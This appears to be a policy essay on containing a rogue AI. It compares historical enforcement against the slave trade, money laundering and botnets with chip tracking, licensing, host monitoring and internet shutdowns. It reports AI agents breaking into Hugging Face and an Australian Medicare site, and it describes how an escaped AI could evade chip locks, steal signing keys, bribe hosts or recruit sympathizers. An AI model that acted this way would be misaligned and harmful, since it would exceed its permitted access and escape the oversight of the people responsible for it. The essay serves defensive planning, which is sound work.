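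Slave traders could change flags at sea, but they had to land their captives somewhere. A government that controlled the ports could stop them there with police and magistrates, which took far less effort than searching an ocean with a navy. Britain's use of force worked mostly by getting that government to act against the trade.

The timing of the attack also helped. According to Bethell's essay, this was probably the first Brazilian government since independence with enough authority and money to defy the slave owners, and a temporary glut of enslaved workers made that easier. If the attack had come 20 years earlier, the government might have wanted to comply but been unable to.

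Britain could not treat stronger countries this way. When it claimed a right in 1841 to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, the United States objected so fiercely that Britain backed down. In 1858 Britain withdrew patrols from Cuban waters for fear that the United States might seize Cuba. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its Civil War. Cuba, the last large market, banned further slave imports in 1867. Its trade outlasted Brazil's by more than a decade, partly because the United States had protected ships flying its flag. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade, but the campaign took 60 years.

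### What Britain paid, and why

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died, most of them from disease. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Quarrels over searching ships also damaged Britain's relations with France and led to a war scare with the United States.

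Enforcing the rule on others cost Britain far less than obeying it. The diplomats, courts and naval patrols cost 0.05 percent of national income a year, less than a thirtieth of the total. Compensation to British slave owners, who received £20 million after Parliament voted to free their slaves in 1833, came to another 0.09 percent. Most of the rest was business that Britain lost, chiefly from giving up the slave trade and from weaker trade with its sugar colonies.

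Kaufmann and Pape find no material gain that would explain why Britain kept going, and instead credit religion and close elections. Protestants outside the Church of England made up about a fifth of voters after 1832, and many believed that God would punish the country for slavery. The two main parties' vote shares usually differed by less than a fifth, so neither could risk offending these voters. Gwee and Tan likewise find that moral conviction best explains how members of Parliament voted on whether to keep the patrols. The private benefit to British governments was a better chance of staying in office, but it depended on a voting bloc that few causes can count on for so long.

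### Money laundering and the dollar

Money laundering, or disguising where criminal money came from, resembles a weakest-link problem because a launderer turned away by a hundred careful banks can use one careless bank and then move the money from there to the others. In the 1990s, Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, licensed some 400 banks that existed only on paper and shared a mailbox.

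The leading industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It writes standards that, among other things, require countries to make money laundering a crime and banks to identify their customers. It cannot pass laws or punish anyone, but it can publish a list of countries that fall short of its standards.

White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* explains that experts from other governments and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) first evaluate a country at length. Countries with serious gaps go on one of two lists. Those on the "grey list" have promised to fix the gaps by agreed dates and accept closer monitoring, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The "blacklist" is for high-risk countries, and FATF can ask its members to take measures against them.

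A listing hurts because it can cut a country's banks off from dollar payments. A bank in a small country usually can't make these payments by itself, so it keeps an account at a larger bank, called a correspondent, which sends them through the American banking system. American regulators can fine the correspondent heavily for handling dirty money, so it has to check customers from a listed country more closely, and it may decide they aren't worth the trouble. If it closes the small bank's account and no other correspondent will take over, that bank's customers can't easily pay for imports or receive money from abroad.

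The US Treasury can also cut off a single bank. In February 2018 it proposed barring ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, from the American financial system, accusing it of large-scale money laundering. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, although the Treasury had only published a proposal. Latvia soon banned its banks from serving many kinds of shell companies, which have no real business of their own.

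The United States can close a foreign bank's account in New York without the consent of that bank's government, which is closer to real enforcement than anything in the smallpox campaign. The country can keep its bad laws, but its banks become much less useful to launderers who want dollars.

### Better laws, but how much less laundering?

Laws changed quickly. FATF named 23 uncooperative countries and territories in 2000 and 2001 and had taken all of them off the list by October 2006. One of them, Nauru, abolished its paper banks. Studies of later listings also find that governments usually improve their compliance within a reasonable time because they fear the economic damage, but the studies disagree about whether that damage is real. Economists at the IMF estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of GDP on average, while other researchers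 have found little effect. Fear may be enough to change what governments do, as it was for many that considered a nuclear program.

Practice has changed less than legislation. Myanmar was the last country to leave the original list, and by 2022 it was on the blacklist. The Cayman Islands had plenty of rules when FATF grey-listed the territory in 2021, but Cayman News Service's *Cayman on FATF 'grey list' over AML compliance* (2021) reports that the authorities had failed to enforce them or punish breaches. FATF removed the territory in 2023, which suggests that a listing can improve enforcement as well as legislation, at least in a place whose economy depends on its banks.

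International rules require firms that set up shell companies to identify their customers. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms comply. Posing as consultants, they sent about 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a shell company. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, including about a fifth in which it asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

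The enforcer, the United States, was therefore one of the weak links, and nobody could blacklist it. A 2021 American law finally required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder. The United Nations drug agency estimated in 2011 that authorities were seizing less than 1 percent of it. That figure is old and rough, but even if the true share were several times higher, authorities would still be missing most of the money.

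A holdout with little left to lose, such as North Korea, is harder to coerce. FATF tells countries to close any branches of North Korean banks and end correspondent relationships with them. But FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* acknowledges that North Korea has become more connected to the international financial system anyway. It often works through front companies and joint ventures, which look like ordinary customers to a bank. North Korean hackers also steal large amounts of cryptocurrency, which moves without correspondent banks.

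The United States bears a small part of the burden. Banks everywhere pay for the checks, and honest customers in poor countries are hurt when a correspondent bank leaves. Somali families have had trouble receiving money from relatives abroad after Western banks closed the accounts of transfer companies. The United States gets information about payments all over the world and a way to punish its enemies without sending soldiers. It would probably want that power even if it cared little about laundering. But using the power too freely gives other countries a reason to build ways of paying that don't involve dollars, as China and Russia have been doing.

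### Conficker and the domain registries

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal or spy controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. Conficker, a program that began spreading in November 2008, created one of the largest. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before, and it infected several million machines, mainly ones whose owners hadn't installed the update.

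Each infected machine used the date to calculate 250 new domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions, because a fixed address would have been easy to block. The operators needed to register only one of these domains to send instructions, so the defenders had to control all 250 to block them.

That was manageable because the defenders could run the same calculation. Microsoft, security companies and the organizations that manage domain names formed a working group and registered the names in advance. When an infected machine tried to connect, it reached one of the defenders' computers, which logged the attempt and sent no commands.

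In March 2009 the operators released a new version that would produce 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread over about 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. Registering the names at $10 each would have cost $500,000 a day, so the working group had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to block them for free. Nearly all of the registries did. No government forced them to, and no single government could have, because each registry was subject to its own country's law.

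The new version also limited the damage from a mistake, because each machine tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names. A name the defenders missed would have reached about 1 percent of the machines that day. The defense was therefore closer to the weaker-link rule than to a strict minimum.

But machines with the new version could pass files directly to each other without using the domain names, and in April the operators used this to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them. After that, the operators seem to have largely abandoned the network, perhaps because so many people were watching it.

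The working group never cleaned the machines. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million were still infected six years later. Countries with national centers that help owners remove such programs had done no better than countries without them. Most of the remaining owners probably never noticed anything wrong, and they had little reason to look because their machines couldn't reach the program's operators.

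### When one government cleans the machines

American judges can authorize the FBI to remove malicious software from private computers without asking the owners first. In August 2023 the FBI took control of servers that ran Qakbot, a botnet that criminals used to prepare ransomware attacks. It redirected the infected machines to its own server, which sent them a program that uninstalled Qakbot. Police in several European countries helped. The FBI found more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, about 200,000 of them in the United States, but those figures don't show how many it cleaned.

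The FBI also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests. By December, Microsoft was seeing new emails spreading Qakbot on a small scale. American prosecutors later said that the group's leader had gone on attacking companies by other methods. Emotet, another large botnet, recovered more fully. Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 and had it delete itself from infected machines that April. Its operators rebuilt it that November, using machines that another botnet had infected.

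A later operation was cleaner but much narrower. Sekoia, a French security company, paid $7 to take over an abandoned internet address that controlled one version of PlugX, a spying program that the United States attributes to hackers working for China. French police and Sekoia worked out how to send the program its built-in command to delete itself. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used this command to remove PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States.

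Sekoia had been seeing signals from 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses a day, and from more than 170 countries over six months. An address isn't the same as a computer, so nobody can say exactly how many computers stayed infected, but the American operation clearly reached only a small share. The FBI's warrants covered computers in the United States, and France had to offer the command to other governments one by one. PlugX also spreads on USB drives, and the command could not clean a drive that wasn't plugged in. The hackers also went on using newer versions of PlugX.

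### Where the successes came from

| | Slave trade | Money laundering | Botnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Ships whose governments allowed searches, then Brazil's ports | Banks that need dollars | Machines that contact a name or server the enforcer controls |
| Main tools | Payments, treaties, patrols, naval force | Lists, fines, loss of dollar access | Blocked names, seized servers, removal commands |
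| Leakage | About 94 percent of captives | Unknown, probably most of the money | Often most of the machines |
| Time | 60 years | 37 years so far | Weeks or months, but some came back |
| Who paid | Mostly Britain | Mostly banks and listed countries | Companies, registries and police |

Each enforcer did best at a point the traffic had to pass through. The Royal Navy faced thousands of voyages at sea but only one government in Brazil. The US Treasury can watch the few banks that clear dollars and ignore most of the others. Whoever controls a botnet's server can reach every machine that connects to it. In the gap-filling model, a chokepoint reduces the number of separate jobs. That helped more than doing each job better, which the Royal Navy had tried for decades.

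A chokepoint works only while there is no way around it. Conficker's operators had a second route ready, and North Korea used cryptocurrency as a workaround. Slave traders were easier to stop because they needed access to the coast.

Enforcers also needed less altruism when they had something to gain. Microsoft was protecting the reputation of Windows, and the FBI was protecting Americans from ransomware. But self-interest limited what they did. The FBI removed malware from American computers and left most foreign ones to other governments, and the Treasury has been stricter with Latvian shell companies than with American ones.

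Cutting off a supply also did little about what had already got through. Most of the people whom traders had smuggled into Brazil remained enslaved, and Brazil didn't abolish slavery until 1888. Conficker stayed on a million machines, but did little harm because it never received the commands it needed. A copy of an AI model might not need commands, so an enforcer would also have to find the machines that still held copies.

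## Could chip controls, technical help and payments close every refuge in advance?

Measures taken before an emergency could close many, but probably not all, of a rogue AI's possible refuges. Few factories make advanced chips, so governments could track most new chips and perhaps require that they work only with permission. Such a system would not cover millions of older chips, smuggled chips, or chips made in countries that refused to join. Technical help and payments could persuade some owners of these chips to cooperate, but the AI might be able to offer them more.

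### Which inputs have few suppliers?

An enforcer can stop a rogue AI at a single point only if the AI depends on an input that has few suppliers and no good substitute. Most of its inputs don't meet these conditions.

| Input | Who would have to refuse | How easily the AI could find another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few makers of new chips, and many thousands of owners of existing ones | Very hard for new chips, easier for existing ones |
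| Electricity | Thousands of utilities, and anyone with a generator | Hard for a large data center, easy for one server |
| Network access | Tens of thousands of network operators | Easy in most countries |
| Money | Thousands of banks and exchanges | Easy, especially with cryptocurrency |
| Human help | Almost anyone | Easy |

Electricity looks like a promising point of control for the largest data centers, which can use as much power as a city. But a server with eight high-end AI chips needs only about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kitchen range with everything on. Such a server can run many of the largest models that anyone can download.

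Chips are different because so few companies can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only major supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that rival states could easily check whether anyone was still producing cutting-edge chips. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work.

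But this chokepoint controls only new chips. The US Treasury can cut off a foreign bank's dollar payments at any time, whereas a chip keeps working for years without help from its maker. Governments and researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep some control over chips after they are sold.

### Tracking, location checks and operating licenses

The simplest method is to track shipments. Makers and distributors record who bought each chip and where it went, and inspectors visit data centers to count the chips. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to either measure. Tracking gives an enforcer a list of possible hosts, but the list goes out of date whenever an owner moves or resells a chip without reporting it.

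A location check tests whether the chip is still at its recorded location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometers away. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. A chip that smugglers had taken to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply, and its owner could not shorten that time. However, an owner who managed to copy the secret key onto a machine in Singapore could fool the check, and one who disconnected the chip could avoid it.

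An operating license goes further. In 2024 the Washington research group CNAS proposed chips that would need valid authorization to work, Axios reports. In one possible version, a licensing authority signs a digital permit that lets a particular chip run for, say, 30 days. The chip checks the signature and stops when the permit expires unless the authority renews it.

If chips stopped working unless their licenses were renewed, an enforcer that controlled the licenses could shut down a data center without the host's consent by letting them expire. Containment would be a true best-shot problem if every chip able to run the AI needed such a license and nobody could get around the lock. The enforcer would also have to know which chips were running the AI. Otherwise it could stop the AI only by withholding every license, which would stop everyone else's work too. Shipment records and location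 checks help an enforcer find hosts, but somebody still has to stop them.

It is unclear how close this technology is. Bill Foster, a member of Congress who used to design chips as a particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. That December, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could show which country the chips are in. But Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location checks and usage controls their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototypes existed.

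Part of the disagreement is probably about how hard the owner will try to defeat the technology. A monitoring tool works well for customers who install it themselves and leave it on, but a lock has to withstand an owner who has physical access to the chip and months to attack it, possibly with help from an AI that is good at finding flaws.

A licensing system would also create a new target. An AI that stole the signing key could license its own chips, and one that took over the authority's systems could let everyone else's licenses lapse. The risk is real, since OpenAI's agents gained access to the company's own stored secrets in 2026. The authority could split its key so that every license needed signatures from three of five governments. A thief would then have to steal three keys, but to block a license, an enforcer would have to persuade three governments to withhold their signatures.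 Nvidia objects to any hidden controls, saying "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025).

### What Congress is considering

In the United States, location checks are closer to becoming law than operating licenses are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to tell whether exported AI chips had gone somewhere they shouldn't. This could be inspections, company statements, or a signal each chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

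Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets the department choose a single method. If the department chooses inspections, they need only be "periodic." Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move their chips first.

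Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the three would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text on December 8 and that the House could vote within days. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a license before it could connect.

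These bills are meant to keep chips out of China, not to contain a rogue AI. The March text of the Chip Security Act covers chips abroad, so it leaves out those in the United States, which has more AI chips than any other country. A chip that stays in its approved data center passes every location check, even if a rogue AI is running on it.

### Old chips, smuggled chips and Chinese chips

A lock on new chips doesn't affect the millions of AI chips that companies already own. Suppose there are 10 million unlocked chips, and makers add 10 million locked ones in the first year and another 20 million in the second. The unlocked share falls from 100 percent to 50 and then to 25, but the number of unlocked chips stays at 10 million. For a weakest-link problem, that number matters more than the share, and it falls only as old chips wear out or their owners give them up.

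In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments speed this up by finding existing chips and gathering them in monitored data centers. They suggest looking for chips through supply records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Their main aim is to stop anyone from training more capable models. They argue that governments could verify that no one is doing so because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so containment has to cover much smaller sites.

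Smuggling adds hosts that are not on any list. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips, and noted that one Nvidia system weighed nearly two tons. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers.

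China also makes its own AI chips, and Huawei is the leading supplier. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China has less and lower-quality computing power than the United States and its allies. This is a serious handicap in training a leading model, but it matters less for running one, because slower chips can do the job if there are enough of them.

An American license would have no effect on a Huawei chip. CNAS acknowledged that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips. Licensing would therefore leave a much smaller weakest-link problem among the countries that make such chips. If three countries make them and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping its locks in place, the chance that all three do is about 73 percent, compared with 13 percent in the earlier example of 200 hosts. Scher and colleagues likewise build their proposal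 around two governments, the United States and China, and expect nearly all the others to follow.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it can restrict an AI through the company that runs it. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

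The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It obeyed, but argued that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It then lifted the controls, and both models were back by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give federal agencies its most advanced models for testing before release.

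One letter had cut off a product that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic knew where its models were running and could turn off access itself, so the government didn't have to find any machines. The company also had a lot to lose, including federal contracts and a planned sale of shares to the public.

As in OpenAI's case, a company that can turn off its own models could not use that power on an escaped copy. The order also restricted who could use the models, so it was not a test of whether anyone could stop a model from running.

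Many substitutes remained available while the two models were offline. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, writing that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws and that China's models were only months behind (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*).

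Using this power may also weaken it. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) links the order to other countries' efforts to develop their own AI. If they succeed, American control over American companies will cover a smaller share of the possible hosts. Using American control over the dollar system can weaken that control in the same way, by encouraging other countries to develop alternatives.

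### What would a weak host need?

Chip controls would leave many hosts that are willing to turn a rogue AI away but might not notice it. OpenAI's new response plan, adopted after the Hugging Face incident, gives an idea of what detection requires. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and it wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically.

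A university or small cloud company could not simply copy this plan, because it usually can't read the reasoning of a model that a customer runs on rented machines. It would also need about five employees to keep even one person on duty at all hours, since a week has 168 hours and people take vacations.

Such a host could start with ordinary security measures. It needs an up-to-date list of its machines and their users, and activity logs that an intruder can't change. It also needs a phone number that outsiders can call at night, and someone on duty who is allowed to disconnect a machine without asking a manager. After a shutdown, it has to change its passwords and rebuild the affected machines, or the AI may come straight back. A donor could probably provide much of this most cheaply through a monitoring center that serves many small hosts.

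Detection would still be unreliable. Anthropic tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each attack ten times. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times, Axios reports. A small host using a donated version of the monitors would be unlikely to do better.

Somebody also has to warn the host, and a case from Australia shows how long this can take even between a leading AI company and a rich country's government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Early on June 19, it broke into a Medicare statistics website run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and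 non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or kept its access.

While reviewing billions of test and training runs, OpenAI documented the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. It told Services Australia 29 days later, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived, three months after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

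Services Australia had a security center that operated around the clock, so it was not an especially weak host, but OpenAI's warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI sent no warning for the first 83. If OpenAI had called a staffed emergency line within a day of documenting the breach, the government would have learned of it about five weeks earlier. A rule requiring such calls would cost very little, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice the breach.

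### Paying states to accept monitoring

Some governments could monitor their data centers but would rather not. Inspectors might see trade secrets or military work, and a country that sells cheap, private computing might lose customers. Scher and colleagues suggest offering such states security and access to AI infrastructure for approved uses, and sanctioning those that still refuse.

The United States has already made similar deals. In November 2025, it allowed state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

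Paying a recipient in chips makes it a bigger host, and the donor can't easily take the chips back. A donor could instead offer computing time in its own data centers, which it can withdraw if the recipient breaks the agreement. Recipients will like this less because the donor can withdraw it. They have seen how little the promises to Ukraine protected it, and how quickly foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's models.

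Payments for monitoring also never end, so each renewal gives a state a chance to raise its price. Suppose monitoring costs each of 20 states 10 a year, so the donor could compensate them all for 200. If the last state holds out for 50, the bill rises to 240. But if the other 19 find out and demand the same at the next renewal, it rises to 1,000.

A donor could limit this by offering everyone the same published price per monitored chip. The donor should also start before an emergency, because a state already sheltering a rogue AI can charge far more to give it up. The last state has less bargaining power if an AI confined there could do only limited damage.

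### When the AI can pay too

Enforcers have had to compete with other payers before. Slave traders bribed officials, and money launderers pay fees to banks. But unlike a virus or a stockpile of uranium, a rogue AI might negotiate for itself, in any language and with thousands of possible hosts at once.

An AI could earn money by selling work such as programming, and one with strong hacking skills could steal large sums. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea.

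The AI would also have an advantage in the bidding, because it needs only one host. Suppose it can spend B a year and there are n hosts that care only about money. It can offer all of B to any one of them, so the enforcer has to pay each host at least B, or n × B in total, to be sure that none accepts. With 200 hosts, an AI that can spend $1 million a year forces the enforcer to spend at least $200 million a year.

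Penalties cost the enforcer less than payments. If an enforcer has a chance p of catching a host and can fine it F, the host will refuse the AI's offer, B, as long as p × F is greater than B. With a 20 percent chance of detection, any fine above $5 million outweighs an offer of $1 million. Fines work on companies whose assets the enforcer can reach, but they do little to deter a government that wants the AI's help in a war.

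The AI may not have to reveal that it is bidding. If it pays its bills on time like an ordinary customer, the host has no reason to ask questions. A host can't refuse an AI it doesn't know about, so payments and fines will work only if hosts check who their customers are, and the shell-company experiment suggests that many firms don't.

Some people might help the AI without being paid. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. An AI that looked for sympathizers might find many more.

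A rogue AI would have trouble buying help, too. Exchanges can freeze its money, it can't advertise without risking discovery, and a host couldn't sue if the AI broke their agreement. A government might also fear an AI it couldn't control more than it wanted the AI's help. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the agents broke into other people's systems, and there is no public sign that they paid or recruited anyone.

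Nobody knows how well an AI would do at paying hosts to run it. That is a reason to rely more on chip locks than on payments to hosts, because a locked chip won't start even if the host has accepted the AI's money.

### How long would the controls last?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, a level of ability that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 77 a year from now and about six a year after that.

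The number of possible hosts would grow as the number of chips required fell. If 200 organizations own enough chips today, and owners with a tenth as many chips are about ten times as common, there would be 2,600 possible hosts after one year. For an even chance that all 200 refuse the AI, each can have at most about a 1 in 290 chance of failing to refuse. With 2,600 hosts, that limit drops to about 1 in 3,750.

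This is close to a worst case. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, not from models that need fewer of them. Epoch's estimate also compares the cheapest way to reach a given score at different times, often with a newer model. An escaped copy of an old model would still need about as much memory as before unless somebody compressed it, though an AI that was good at AI research might be able to do that itself. Defenders benefit from cheaper AI as well, so a model that could break into Hugging Face in 2026 might achieve much less against the defenses of 2028.

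Still, controls on large clusters will miss more and more of the machines that matter. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chip Security Act would cover high-end gaming chips as well as AI chips, but only new exports. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments can leave consumer computers alone, but they concede that this may be impossible if advanced models have already spread or if dangerous uses of AI come to need very little computing power. They gave monitoring consumer computers their lowest readiness rating, and it would be far more intrusive than monitoring data centers. Chip controls would therefore work best against the newest and most demanding models, perhaps for only a year or two before smaller machines could run equally capable ones.

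## Could one government stop a rogue AI that has already spread?

One government probably could not stop a rogue AI that had already spread, because no government can remove it from machines all over the world with a single action. The United States could slow such an AI by disrupting the internet, but it would need other countries' help and would do enormous damage. Shutting down particular data centers would do far less harm, and might be enough if the AI ran in only a few known places and could not move.

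### The case RAND examined

Most plans for dealing with a rogue AI assume that somebody can still find the machines it runs on and switch them off. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers what to do when that is no longer possible. In this scenario, the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer looked for actions that the United States could take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, which is close to the definition of a best shot. The options examined are high-altitude nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown, and AI programs that would fight the rogue AI. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities," and wrote the paper to try to work out whether they are viable.

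Experts disagree about how soon an AI could spread this far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). The same article quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist, who thinks OpenAI's agents did what they had been trained to do in a badly secured test. In October, Anthropic warned that an AI running on hijacked devices would have no central point to shut off. One expert saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning (Geo News, 2026, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*). Nobody has reported a case like the one Vermeer describes; in the Hugging Face incident, the model itself apparently never left OpenAI.

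### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics far beyond the reach of the blast. The pulse creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, and longer wires pick up more energy. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per meter, it puts 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it.

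But each explosion produces a pulse that strong over only a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would reach at least three quarters of the maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the United States without Alaska and Hawaii would take 50 to 100 explosions. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

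0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The United States has thousands of warheads, though it would need suitable designs and enough missiles to carry them. It also could not detonate all the warheads at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses, and nobody knows how long that takes.

It is also unclear how much damage the pulses would do to an AI. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may offer similar protection. Many modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity, which would help. Vermeer doubts that anyone could learn the real effect without setting off a weapon.

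Electromagnetic pulses might damage the electric grid more than the computers running the AI. Losing the grid would hurt an AI that depended on it, but it would also hurt everyone else, and people would need power, phones and computers to fight whatever was left of the AI. If the AI had backups in shielded buildings, the attack could leave it in a better position than before.

The greatest danger is nuclear war, because the launches would look to Russia or China like the start of an American first strike. The United States would have to convince every other nuclear power beforehand that it was aiming at an AI, and then it would no longer be acting alone. Attacking only known data centers would need fewer weapons, but a government that knew where they were could usually shut them down more safely.

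### Turning off the internet

The internet consists of separately owned networks that carry each other's traffic. A government could try to disrupt the messages that direct the traffic, the system that looks up addresses, or the cables themselves. Vermeer finds that each is hard for one country to control.

Every network announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. If the largest networks, which form the backbone of the internet, all withdrew these announcements, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To cause this, the US government would have to control almost all of those networks at once, and most are probably based abroad. If it controlled only the American ones, it might be able to cut the United States off from other countries. That would separate the AI's American copies from its foreign ones but leave both running.

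Shutting down the domain name system looks more promising, but a rogue AI could keep operating without it. The system translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use. At the top are 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine based in the United States and three in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). Many other servers keep copies of the root servers' information, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day after a shutdown. The system exists mainly for people, who can't remember long numbers. An AI could store the numerical addresses it needed, while people would lose access to most websites.

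Cutting physical connections would be more reliable if anyone could cut enough of them. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other. Submarine cables carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents, and more than 600 exist or are planned. Traffic is concentrated, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. The rest could move to satellites, smaller exchange points, and private cables owned by large technology companies. Disconnecting every exchange point would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country.

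*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that a government doesn't need a complete shutdown to disrupt a rogue AI, but concedes that the AI would probably keep spreading. How much a partial shutdown would help depends on how much data the AI needs to send. If its files take up one terabyte, copying them takes about 13 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second, and about 22 hours over a satellite link of 100 megabits per second. A partial shutdown that left only slower connections could therefore greatly slow the spread of a large model. But a short message takes less than a second over either connection, so the existing copies could keep working together.

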